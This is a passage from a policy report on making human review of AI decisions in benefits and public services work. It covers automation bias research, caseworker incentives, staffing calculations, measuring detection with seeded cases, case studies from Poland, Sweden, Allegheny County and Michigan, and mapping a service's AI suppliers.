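There is good reason to doubt that advisers thought the profiles were right often enough to justify a low override rate. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local offices said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Some advisers also chose answers in the interview that would produce the profile they wanted, which the statistics then recorded as agreement with the computer. An office that counts only overrides will miss this kind of disagreement, so it should also log any answer that a caseworker changes after seeing the result.

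In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) criticises earlier research for focusing on the limits of human thinking and neglecting the setting in which people work. Her study of the Polish offices finds four types of factor that explain why advisers went along with a system they disliked: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Other accounts of the same system give examples of each.

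The policy was contradictory. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* recounts critics' complaints that the previous arrangement left too much to advisers' discretion. The ministry wanted more uniform procedures, yet it made the software advisory and left the final decision to the same advisers. An adviser could reasonably conclude that she had a power she wasn't supposed to use. An earlier study, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), also discusses electronic surveillance of staff among the policy factors.

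How the work was organised mattered at least as much. In 2014 the average career counsellor had 863 clients, according to OECD's *Capacity assessment of the public employment services*. Staff lacked time to consider profiles in detail and feared trouble from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they too feared scrutiny from above.

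Advisers had too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the system. They also differed in how much responsibility they were willing to take for their own decisions.

An adviser could see the profile, but the technology made it hard to judge whether it suited the person in front of her. The preset answers left out much of what she knew. For example, she had to record one main reason for registering as unemployed, even if the person had several. She had to justify her choice only if she departed from the recommendation.

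Jobseekers couldn't appeal against the profile itself, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, though many complained under administrative law. The adviser's override was the only routine way to correct a mistake.

Poland's audit office found the profiling system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in profile III. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified in statute which personal data the tool could use. The government abolished profiling by December 2019, but not because oversight was weak. It never tried giving advisers more time or protecting them when they disagreed, so nobody knows how much that would have helped.

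### Experiments on following advice

Unlike field cases such as Poland's, experiments can separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the workload, though most of these experiments concern doctors.

EDPS cites research from 1999 on automation bias, in which people often followed a system's recommendation even when it conflicted with their training. Newer experiments have found the same tendency in specialists. In 2023, researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. At every level of experience, accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong.

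Having the system explain its recommendations could help the reviewer spot bad reasoning, but an explanation may also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. In a 2021 study, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short written cases. Some cases came with a recommendation from a machine-learning model, and the researchers varied the explanation attached to it. When the recommendation was wrong and the explanation was limited but easy to understand, the clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often.

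Other studies that EDPS cites disagree with each other. One from 2021 found that explanations can increase over-reliance, while one from 2023 found that they can reduce it, particularly when the task is difficult, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain from being right. Simple explanations therefore had opposite effects in the two experiments. The results may differ because some explanations make the answer easier to check than others. "Refused because income exceeds the limit" is simple, but the caseworker still has to find the income. A link to the line in the bank statement is just as simple and lets her check the figure in seconds.

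*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Some participants received a prediction from an algorithm, and others received the same prediction from a human expert. Participants didn't follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. In the second, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants in the third didn't show this pattern, possibly because the study took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm.

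That is only partly reassuring, because people who defer too much to human experts, and equally to machines, would pass this test and still approve wrong refusals. For a benefits office, the relevant comparison is between caseworkers who see a wrong recommendation and caseworkers who see none.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors averaged about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with about 85% for the rest. All 44 had taken a course in using AI that covered how to judge its output critically, and they could choose whether to consult the recommendations. The trial was small, and diagnosis differs from deciding a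 claim, but the result suggests that a training course may not be sufficient protection.

Training probably still helps if it covers the system's errors. EDPS recommends showing staff a sample of cases the system got wrong, and cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. Sterz and colleagues, however, describe the evidence on training as inconsistent. The example office could build a course from its own model's mistakes, which would at least teach caseworkers what those mistakes look like.

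### What the reviewer's employer wants

The EDPS reports that the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, ran field experiments with 1,400 professionals making hiring and lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from one of two AI systems, only one of which was designed to reduce discrimination, and others saw no recommendations. The professionals did not tend to prefer the fair recommendations to the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or only implied them.

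This problem can affect public bodies as well as private firms. Public bodies rarely seek a profit, but they do want to clear a backlog or stay within a budget, and staff notice. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, employees were formally responsible for checking debt notices, yet many processed them without proper review. EDPS attributes this partly to internal policies and performance targets that prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy. In its account, the employees had the power and the understanding to intervene, but the fourth condition was not met.

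Sterz and colleagues describe a related problem, in which one person has two conflicting jobs. A hiring manager who must find the best candidates and also prevent unfair rejections will sometimes have to choose between the two goals. The caseworkers in the example office are in the same position if they must clear 10,000 claims a week and also catch the AI's errors. The office can reduce the conflict by moving the weekly clearance target from individual caseworkers to managers, who can respond to a backlog by asking for more staff. The person who promised savings from the AI should also not be the reviewers' line manager.

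A target for overrides would be a mistake too. If managers expect every caseworker to change 5% of recommendations, each will find 5% to change, whether or not they are wrong. Even without a target, people in badly designed oversight jobs may override outputs just to feel needed, as Sterz and colleagues note. The office has to measure separately how many wrong recommendations its staff correct and how many right ones they wrongly change.

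Reviewers' motivation depends partly on knowing that their work has an effect. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on research into job design, argues that motivating work makes reviewers more likely to have the right intentions, though it can't stop someone who means harm. A benefits office could simply tell caseworkers what happened after they overrode a refusal, since at present they may never find out whether they were right.

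### What the screen shows first

The most direct defence against automation bias is to have the caseworker decide before she sees the recommendation. EDPS describes radiology departments that encourage doctors to do this, and says it can reduce the bias. According to Sterz and colleagues, it should work because a recommendation acts as an anchor, and people who have seen it notice the evidence that agrees with it.

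However, deciding from scratch takes five times as long as reviewing, so the example office has time to do it only for the 3,000 proposed refusals, as assumed in the previous section's procedure.

When the caseworker and the AI disagree, a second caseworker can settle the case, but one who sees the first caseworker's decision will tend to agree with it, for the same reason that people agree with machines. EDPS calls this arrangement the sequential form of the "four-eyes principle" and considers it well suited to high-stakes administrative decisions when time allows. It also describes a parallel form, in which neither person knows what the other decided, which it says limits the bias from the first judgement. The parallel form seems better for disputed refusals, because the office wants an independent view from the second caseworker. If the first caseworkers are always right, they will disagree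 with the AI on the 150 wrong refusals, and deciding those again from scratch will take another 75 hours. The office has only 50 hours left, all set aside for checking automatic grants, so it would have to give up those checks and find another 25 hours.

A cheaper option is a forced pause, in which the screen shows the file but holds back the recommendation, or the approval button, for a minute or two. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case for some time before deciding partly counters the anchoring effect. People liked the system less when it did this. An office that chooses its interface based on staff preference may therefore choose the version that produces more errors.

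Designers also have to choose whether to show the reviewer a score or the evidence. For example, a model might count a £900 payment from a claimant's mother as income. A caseworker who sees only "refuse, 94% confidence" has no way to discover this. If the screen shows the line from the claimant's bank statement, she will probably recognise a family loan, or at least phone the claimant to check.

The EDPS wants systems to provide both a confidence score and a clear rationale. An office can use the scores to give caseworkers more time for files where the model's confidence was low. But a model can also give wrong answers high scores, and the errors with the highest scores will then get the least attention. Sterz and colleagues again find the evidence on confidence scores inconsistent. It would be safer for the office to use the score to allocate time but hide it from the caseworker until she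 has decided.

Evidence can also mislead, because a reviewer who sees three highlighted passages may read only those. The screen should also list the documents the model couldn't read and anything in the file that supports a different conclusion. If the AI component is a language model, links to the original documents are better than a written justification, which could mislead the reviewer, as the explanations in the antidepressant study apparently did.

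### Who has to give reasons

Advisers using the Polish system had to give a justification only when they departed from its recommendation. The Home Office's immigration tool, IPIC, works similarly. Training manuals obtained by Privacy International and reported on by the Guardian in November 2024 show that officials who reject a recommendation must write an explanation and tick boxes giving their reasons. To accept one, they only have to click a button and confirm that the case record is up to date.

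Asking people to explain an override in writing helps whoever handles an appeal and shows the technical team where the model goes wrong, but it also makes disagreeing more work. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after an override may stop overriding when they can't think of a good explanation, even if they suspect an error. They don't test this hypothesis. It fits what happened in Poland, but advisers there had so many other reasons to agree that the effect of the paperwork can't be isolated.

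In the example office, overriding a recommendation already takes much longer than accepting it. A caseworker who accepts one spends six minutes on the file. If she overrides it, she also has to decide the claim herself, which takes another 30 minutes, and a written reason might add five more, for a total of 41. If she has a daily quota, each override leaves her less time for her other claims.

If reviewers must give reasons for every decision, overriding a recommendation no longer takes more paperwork than accepting it, though the reviewer still needs time to decide the claim again. At one minute each, the reasons would take the office 167 hours a week, and within a month many would read "agree with recommendation". A narrower question would work better, such as which document settled the claim. The question is the same for acceptances and overrides, and the reviewer can answer it in a few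 words but has to open the file to do so. If the office can't spare 167 hours, it could ask the question for all overrides and a random tenth of acceptances. With 500 overrides and 9,500 acceptances a week, that is 1,450 answers, or about 24 hours.

### The staffing sum

The EDPS says that organisations must give people enough time to review, and that how much time they need depends on the judgement involved. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. The office therefore has to time real reviews before it sets the number of staff.

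Suppose the example office keeps case-by-case approval for all 10,000 claims. At six minutes per claim, reviewing takes 1,000 of the 1,750 hours. At ten minutes, it takes 1,667 hours, which still fits in theory and leaves 83 hours.

Those 83 hours have to cover everything else, including the half-hour it takes to decide a claim after an override. That is enough time for caseworkers to decide 167 claims, but the AI gets 500 wrong. The more of these errors they spot, the further behind they fall, so the staffing level unintentionally limits how many errors the office can find without building a backlog.

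Caseworkers also go on holiday, fall ill and attend training. If that takes 15% of their time, the office has 1,488 hours a week and not 1,750:

| Time per review | Reviewing 10,000 claims | Deciding 500 wrong ones again | Total | Caseworkers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 1,000 hours | 250 hours | 1,250 hours | 43 |
| 10 minutes | 1,667 hours | 250 hours | 1,917 hours | 65 |

With its 50 caseworkers, the office can spend about seven minutes and 25 seconds on each review, provided nobody wrongly suspects a correct recommendation. Each false alarm takes another half-hour.

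If 8,000 of the claims need five minutes each and the other 2,000 have thick medical files that need 20, the office needs 1,333 hours for reviewing, an average of eight minutes a claim. A manager may then set eight minutes as the standard for every file. Caseworkers will meet it easily on the short files but skim the medical ones, where the model probably makes most of its mistakes. The office would do better to set separate times for the two kinds of claim and let caseworkers exceed them without asking permission. On these figures, including absences and the 500 repeat decisions, it would need 54 caseworkers, four more than it has.

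## Testing whether human review works

Even if the example office hires the four extra caseworkers and gives everyone enough time for each file, it won't know how many of the AI's 500 weekly errors its caseworkers correct. Organisations' own accounts of their checking are little help. In survey figures cited in the ICO's draft impact assessment, 84% of organisations using AI say they check its outputs and 67% report significant checking, but nobody measured what the checks caught.

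### Why an override rate proves little

Most offices can easily find their override rate, the share of AI recommendations that reviewers change. Suppose reviewers change 100 of 10,000 recommendations a week, or 1%. If the AI gets 1% of claims wrong and reviewers catch every error, no wrong decisions remain. If the AI gets 5% wrong, at least 400 wrong decisions go out each week. The override rate is the same in both cases, so a low rate can mean either an accurate system or inattentive reviewers.

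A high rate is no more reassuring, because some overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one. To judge a review, an office needs three numbers:

- *e*, the AI's error rate.
- *d*, the detection rate.
- *f*, the false override rate, which is the share of correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly change.

Reviewers miss a share 1 − *d* of the wrong recommendations, which leaves errors in *e*(1 − *d*) of all claims. They also spoil a share *f* of the correct recommendations, which adds errors in (1 − *e*)*f* of all claims. The error rate after review is therefore:

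*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

In the example office *e* is 5%. Suppose caseworkers detect 40% of the wrong recommendations. They correct 200 a week and miss 300, and the result then depends on how many of the 9,500 correct recommendations they change:

| False override rate | Errors missed | Errors added | Wrong decisions a week | Overrides a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 0 | 300 | 200 |
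| 1% | 300 | 95 | 395 | 295 |
| 2.1% | 300 | 200 | 500 | 400 |
| 3% | 300 | 285 | 585 | 485 |

Without any review, the office would make 500 wrong decisions. With review and a false override rate of 3%, it makes 585, so the review adds 85 errors. A manager might still think the review is working, because reviewers override 485 decisions, nearly 5% of claims, and the AI is wrong in 5%.

Review breaks even when the errors it adds equal the errors it removes, which is when (1 − *e*)*f* = *ed*, or *f* = *ed*/(1 − *e*). For the office, this is 0.05 × 0.4 ÷ 0.95, or about 2.1%. This break-even rate is low because there are 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one, and it falls as the AI improves. If the AI were wrong in only 1% of claims, the same caseworkers would add more errors than they removed if their false override rate were above about 0.4%.

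False overrides also mean that review must detect a larger share of errors to do as well as deciding 2,000 random claims from scratch. A false override rate of 1% raises the required detection rate from 20% to 39%.

The formula assumes that overriding a wrong recommendation produces the right outcome. This is true if the only choice is between granting and refusing, but a caseworker who overturns a wrong refusal can still award the wrong amount. If a quarter of the 200 corrections go wrong in ways like this, the office is left with 445 wrong decisions instead of 395.

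The formula also counts all errors equally, although a wrong refusal usually does more harm than a wrong grant. Suppose the rates of 40% and 1% apply to grants and refusals alike. Caseworkers correct 60 of the 150 wrong refusals, but they also turn 1% of the 6,650 correct grants into refusals, which adds about 67. Wrong refusals rise from 150 to about 157 a week even though the total number of errors falls. The office should therefore calculate wrong refusals and wrong grants separately. It could also have a second caseworker confirm every change from a grant to a refusal, about 207 claims a week on these figures.

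### A trial before launch

Before the system affects anyone, an office can estimate both rates by running it on closed claims. Experienced staff first agree on the right outcome for each claim. Some caseworkers then decide the claims with the AI's recommendations and others without them. The second group is needed because caseworkers using the AI can make fewer mistakes than the AI alone and still make more than caseworkers working without it.

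People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem as particularly hard to fix and cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Making half of the recommendations in a trial wrong would save time, but it would probably overstate the share of errors that caseworkers will catch in ordinary work.

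At the AI's real error rate of 5%, the office needs 2,000 files to include 100 wrong recommendations. Reviewing them takes 200 hours, or four hours for each of 50 caseworkers. With 1,900 correct recommendations, the office can estimate the false override rate fairly precisely. If caseworkers override 1% of them, the true rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.5%, which is below the break-even point.

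The office should decide what result it will accept before it sees the results. Even if the result is good, reviewers may have done better in the test than they do in their daily work, because they know it is a test and have no queue of claimants waiting.

### Second decisions on a sample

After launch, the office can take a random sample of finished claims and have other caseworkers decide them again without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. Checking 400 claims this way takes 200 hours. If the office's true error rate after review is 3.95%, the sample will contain about 16 wrong decisions, and the office can conclude that its error rate is between 2% and 6%.

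The sample gives a much less precise estimate of detection. It will contain only about 20 wrong recommendations, of which reviewers will have corrected about eight, so the estimated detection rate will have a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points either way.

Caseworkers who decide claims a second time can also be wrong. If they make mistakes in 2% of claims, they will dispute about eight correct decisions in the sample, as well as the 16 wrong ones. A third person should therefore settle each disagreement before anyone counts it as an error.

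An office can estimate false overrides in fewer hours by sampling overrides separately. Of the 295 overrides a week, 95 change a correct recommendation. Deciding 100 of the overrides again takes 50 hours and should show that about 32 were mistaken, which implies a false override rate between roughly 0.7% and 1.3%. However, sampling only overrides misses the incorrect recommendations that caseworkers accepted.

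### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case that the office places among a caseworker's real work, with a recommendation it knows is wrong. The office therefore doesn't have to search thousands of files for errors, and caseworkers handle the case as they would any other.

If reviewers correct 40 of 100 seeded cases, the estimated detection rate is 40%, plus or minus about 10 points. Assuming a false override rate of 1%, the office would make 445 wrong decisions a week at 30% detection and 345 at 50%. Both are better than no review, so 100 cases are enough to show that review helps. Halving the margin of error would take 400 cases.

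The results are of little use for assessing individual caseworkers, who see only two seeded cases each. At two a week, measuring one person's detection rate to within 10 percentage points would take almost a year.

The office must never put a false recommendation on a live claim, because a caseworker who missed it would be refusing a real person. It can protect claimants in the following ways:

- Build the test from a closed claim with the identifying details changed, or invent one.
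- Attach a marker that caseworkers can't see and that blocks letters, payments and changes to real records. Check that the block works before using it.
- Direct phone calls and letters about the case to the testing team, since a careful caseworker may try to contact the claimant.
- Tell the caseworker as soon as she has made her decision, and leave the case out of the service's statistics.
- Allow time for the tests, so that real claimants don't wait longer. Reviewing 100 cases takes 10 hours, and deciding 40 of them again takes another 20.

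Staff should know that the office uses seeded cases, but not which cases are seeded. If managers use the results to punish caseworkers, the caseworkers will protect themselves by overriding anything that looks odd, and the false override rate will rise.

### What airports have learned from test images

Airport security has used seeded cases for many years. Threat image projection adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener spots it, then gives her feedback. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who detect less than a minimum share of the test images must retrain and pass a test before they can go back to screening.

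The images need to look real. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners at a European airport rate 600 of the images. After correcting for how they chose the sample, they found that 34% looked unrealistic, for example because the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay where no terrorist would hide it. The share was 65% when the system placed the weapon among loose items in a tray and 8% when it placed the weapon in a bag.

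Screeners at the airport detected 88% of test images on average. Riz à Porta and colleagues think hit rates like this probably overstate how well screeners detect real threats. They still consider them useful for comparing screeners, because people who do well on the test images also do better in certification tests. A benefits office should expect the same overstatement if it tests reviewers with invented errors, which can be too obvious, such as an income of £90,000 in a claim from a student. Reusing mistakes that the AI has actually made would be better.

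Testing also changes how people work. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls when only 10% of the displays contained a T. The students found more Ts when the researchers added extra displays with a T and gave feedback afterwards. In a later experiment with two possible targets, the benefit depended on how often the extra displays showed the same target, and it didn't carry over well to the other one. Further tests suggested that the extra displays helped mainly by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the improvement.

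The result comes from people finding a letter on a screen, which is very different from reading a benefit claim, so it may not carry over. If it does, reviewers in an office that plants only misread bank statements as test errors will get better at finding those, and the measured detection rate will overstate how well they catch other errors. The office should plant different kinds of error and report a detection rate for each.

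Hit rates also leave out false alarms. A caseworker who overrode everything would catch every seeded error, so an office needs the sample of overrides as well.

Even a daily test is of little use if nobody collects the results. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 audit of how the United States trains and tests its airport screeners, found the projection data too incomplete to show national trends. Airports had not submitted all their results to the national database because, according to GAO, software was incompatible and results did not upload automatically. The screening agency has since acted on GAO's recommendation to fix this.

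US airports also use covert tests, in which testers the screeners don't recognise try to carry knives, guns or simulated bombs through the checkpoint. A benefits office could similarly submit an invented claim through its public website. Unlike a case inserted straight into a caseworker's queue, this would show whether the system reads the documents properly and whether the caseworker gets them.

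### What appeals reveal

Counting appeals takes no extra work, and it can show that something is badly wrong. In Michigan, a computer system called MiDAS began processing unemployment claims in 2013 and issued fraud findings against tens of thousands of people. The state's auditor found that only 8% of the fraud findings were upheld on appeal, according to Michigan Public (2016).

But few of the accused appealed. They had 30 days to do so, and the auditor found that many had never received a notice. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency counted 4,955 fraud cases resolved through appeals and 62,784 in which the person had not appealed (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). When it reviewed the unappealed cases, it reversed about 70% of them. The absence of an appeal was therefore almost no evidence that the accusation was right.

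A successful appeal doesn't always mean the reviewer made a mistake, since claimants often bring new evidence. For each successful appeal, the office should record whether the decisive document was already in the file when the caseworker reviewed it. If it was, the review failed, and if it wasn't, the office may have asked the claimant the wrong questions. Like review on request, appeals miss nearly all claims that were wrongly granted.

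### Comparing reviewers and groups

An average detection rate of 40% could mean that every caseworker catches two errors in five, or that some catch most errors and others approve everything. The rate could also be much lower than average for claimants whose documents are in another language.

Reviewers can be compared fairly only if their cases are alike. If the most experienced caseworker gets the hardest files, she will override more often and may have more decisions reversed on appeal. An office can avoid this problem by assigning files at random within each type of claim. For each claimant group, it should report detection and false overrides separately, because two groups can have the same override rate but different errors. For example, caseworkers might correct wrong refusals for one group and wrongly refuse people in another.

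Small samples make all such comparisons imprecise. If 20 of the 100 seeded cases concern disabled claimants and caseworkers detect eight, the margin of error on the detection rate is again more than 20 percentage points either way. The office can combine several months of results or seed more cases for groups it is worried about.

### Swedish jobseekers

Sweden's public employment service makes such comparisons possible because it assigns caseworkers almost at random once jobseekers have chosen a time for an online meeting. An algorithm uses 26 pieces of information to predict whether the person will find work within six months. It recommends that they either search independently or join a programme, such as coaching or training. The caseworker sees the recommendation but not the score, interviews the jobseeker and decides.

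In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) studied 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made about people who became unemployed in 2022. On average, caseworkers departed from the recommendation in 13.5% of cases.

Rambjer tested whether caseworkers were better than the algorithm at choosing who could manage without a programme. She measured the share of people left to search independently who found full-time work within six months. Nobody can observe how someone sent to a programme would have done without it, so she compared caseworkers, some of whom left nearly everyone to search independently. She used the pattern across caseworkers to estimate what would have happened if they had left everyone above a given score to do so. This is reasonable because jobseekers were allocated to caseworkers at random, so differences in the results are unlikely to come from differences in the jobseekers.

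Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm, although 71% did better than random choice. If the algorithm, rather than the caseworkers, had chosen the same number of people to search independently, the employment rate in that group would have been 1.3 percentage points higher. The service put the algorithm's own accuracy at only 68%, compared with 57% for random classification.

Overriding the algorithm also seems to have left fewer jobseekers in work. The share in full-time work after six months was 1.4 percentage points lower for a caseworker with the average override rate than for one who never overrode the algorithm. After 12 months the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

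The results of overrides varied widely with the caseworker's reason. For certain recommendations, the service required caseworkers to record why they disagreed, and Rambjer compared the employment rate for each reason with an expected rate of about 56%. When caseworkers left someone to search independently because they thought the person would find work easily, the rate was about 7 percentage points higher than expected. When the person already had some work or was about to start a job, it was 23.5 points higher. When the jobseeker had simply declined the programme, it was 32 points lower. An office that records reasons can use the same analysis to find out which kinds of override to encourage.

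The results by group are harder to judge. The algorithm recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden. Rambjer thinks this gap was bigger than the groups' job prospects justified. Caseworkers narrowed it, mostly by sending more Swedish-born people to programmes, and the final shares were 15.3% and 12.7%. But more overriding was associated with lower employment among the Swedish-born after six months, and there was no clear effect on employment among immigrants.

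The study doesn't give a detection rate or a false override rate, because nobody knows which recommendations were right. Some overrides also followed eligibility rules, and Rambjer thinks caseworkers may have had aims other than the algorithm's. Still, the caseworkers were free to disagree and often did, and the results were on average slightly worse than if they had followed the algorithm.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

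Reviewers did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool also flags the highest-risk cases as "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated.

Because of a technical fault, the tool sometimes calculated the score from wrong data, for example recording a zero where a family had a history with the service. The result was close to a set of seeded cases, which nobody could ethically have created on purpose. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

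Staff investigated 66% of all flagged cases, but only 57% of those flagged in error. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases shown with scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. The investigations supported these choices, as social workers offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, and in 15% of the others in that range.

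Staff declined to investigate 34% of all flagged cases, so they would have rejected many of the wrong flags even if they couldn't tell them from the right ones. The 57% therefore doesn't imply a detection rate of 43%. A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the tool should have calculated, and even a correctly calculated score can be a poor guide to whether a child is in danger.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to the original records was an important reason for the result. Staff had heard the call and could look up the family's history, including the data that the tool had got wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so newer staff might not do as well. The study is retrospective and can't separate these causes. Staff seem to have corrected for the fault in individual cases without recognising that it existed, so an office has good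 reason to look for patterns in its overrides.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan offers a comparison between computer decisions with and without staff involvement. The agency's final review covered fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed:

| How the agency made the finding | Cases | Share reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
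| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 computer-only cases (Associated Press, 2017). The 85% figure covers more cases, so it is the better one to use.

The error rate was roughly half as high in cases involving staff, but this doesn't show that human review caused the difference. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency didn't choose at random which cases to refer to staff. Staff also contacted the claimant in these cases, according to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), so any benefit may have come from asking people for their side of the story rather than from a second look at the file.

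The review covered only people who had received a fraud penalty, so its figures also leave out everyone an investigator cleared and can't be used to calculate a detection rate. If 85% of the referred accusations had been wrong, investigators would have had to drop about 62,000 wrong ones to bring the share down to 44%, even if they never dropped a correct one. That is almost as many as all the findings under review, so the referred cases were probably stronger from the start.

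The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

Even with these reservations, 44% is a terrible result for cases that went to an investigator. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan agency's interim count of the cases with staff involvement, explains much of it. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages for a whole quarter over all its weeks. Someone who worked for the first six weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned wages while claiming benefits. After the US Department of Labor disallowed the practice, the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some of the reversed findings may have been correct but impossible to prove.

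Averaging wages is a fixed rule, not AI, but it shows a limit of human review that also applies to AI. Staff in Allegheny could compare the score with records that the fault hadn't affected. Michigan's investigators were working under the same rule that had produced the accusation, so repeating the calculation would only have confirmed the accusation.

Second decisions by colleagues would have had the same weakness, because the colleagues would have averaged the wages too. So an office should have someone from outside the service, such as a lawyer who handles appeals, decide part of each sample from the law and the claimant's own documents.

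## Finding which suppliers a service depends on

If a caseworker can't open a claimant's file, better review won't help the claimant. The example office bought its AI component from one company, which may use a second company's model and run it on a third company's computers. The office has a contract only with the first, so it has to work out for itself which other companies could stop the service.

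### Drawing a dependency map

A dependency map lists everything a service needs to meet its duties, and the company behind each item. An office that starts from its software inventory will end up with hundreds of products and little idea which ones matter, so it should start from the public's side:

1. Write the duty in one sentence, such as "pay eligible people on time".
2. List each step that leads to it, from the claimant filling in a form to the money reaching her account. Include anything that happens by post or phone.
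3. For each step, name the application, then trace what it needs to run: the model, the cloud, the identity service that logs people in, the network and staff tools such as email.
4. Find the company that actually runs each item. A reseller's name isn't enough.
5. Record each item's maximum tolerable outage, meaning the longest the service can do without it before the outage causes unacceptable harm.
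6. Record the substitute, then trace the substitute's suppliers in the same way.
7. Date every entry, and check it again when a supplier changes its model, its cloud or its owner.

Part of the example office's map might look like this, with invented companies and limits:

| Item | Company that runs it | Maximum tolerable outage | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online claim form | Cloud company A | 3 days | Paper forms |
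| Claimants' login | Identity company B | 3 days | Identity checks at the counter |
| Application that recommends grants and refusals | Reseller C, on company A's cloud | 1 week | Caseworkers decide by hand |
| Model inside that application | Model company D | 1 week | Caseworkers decide by hand |
| Claimants' files | Cloud company A | 1 day | None |
| Caseworkers' login and email | Software company E | 1 day | None |

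The limit for going without the model is one week. By then, a backlog of 6,500 claims has built up, and managers have decided that they can't let it grow any further.

If company D withdraws its model, the office's work is seriously disrupted, but caseworkers can still decide claims by hand. If company A's cloud fails, the office loses both the recommendations and the files that caseworkers need to decide claims by hand. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several things that were meant to back each other up. Company A is also a single point of failure, since losing it stops the whole service. An office that traced only the AI component would have missed both this risk and its dependence on company E.

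### Tracing a model through other companies' products

A model can reach an agency by several routes at once. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) describes how this happened with Anthropic's model Claude. The data analysis company Palantir built Claude into its platforms, Microsoft put it into its Copilot assistant, and Amazon offers it through Bedrock, a service for using AI models. These products are all widespread in the US government. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that Amazon had also offered Claude in its cloud regions for secret and top secret work, and that contractors had built working systems on it.

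An agency that bought products that include Claude from Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon might have thought it had three independent suppliers. When the US government ordered agencies to stop using Claude in February 2026, a search for contracts with Anthropic would not have found these products. Some products can switch to another model, so losing Claude doesn't necessarily stop them. The agency's map of its suppliers should record whether each product can switch and whether anyone has tried it.

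Goodwin and Salem add that agencies can't readily identify software written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, once it is finished. This makes it very hard to remove every trace of a company, but it matters less for continuity, because finished code keeps running after the tool is gone. The agency may lose the ability to repair the code quickly, though, if its programmers have come to rely on the tool. An office can list the tool among the things its maintenance team needs, and can probably tolerate losing it for longer than the model that reads claims.

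To find hidden uses, the office can ask its suppliers the questions in a guide that The National Law Review published for companies in June 2026, after the US restricted access to two Anthropic models. The guide covers direct and indirect connections to a model, and services that other companies manage. It also covers three technical details that are easy to overlook:

- An alias is a name such as "latest" that the supplier can point at a different model without telling anyone.
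- Routing logic chooses a model for each request, so one application may use several.
- Fallback behaviour sends requests to another model when the usual one fails.

Any of these can bring in a model that the contract doesn't mention. Besides asking, the office could request a week of logs that record which model answered each query.

A software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a piece of software, can also help identify suppliers. In June 2026 GAO recommended that US agencies get more guidance on using these lists, according to FedScoop's *Outdated, conflicting guidance causes cloud procurement problems, watchdog says*. However, the lists may leave out a model that the software calls over the internet.

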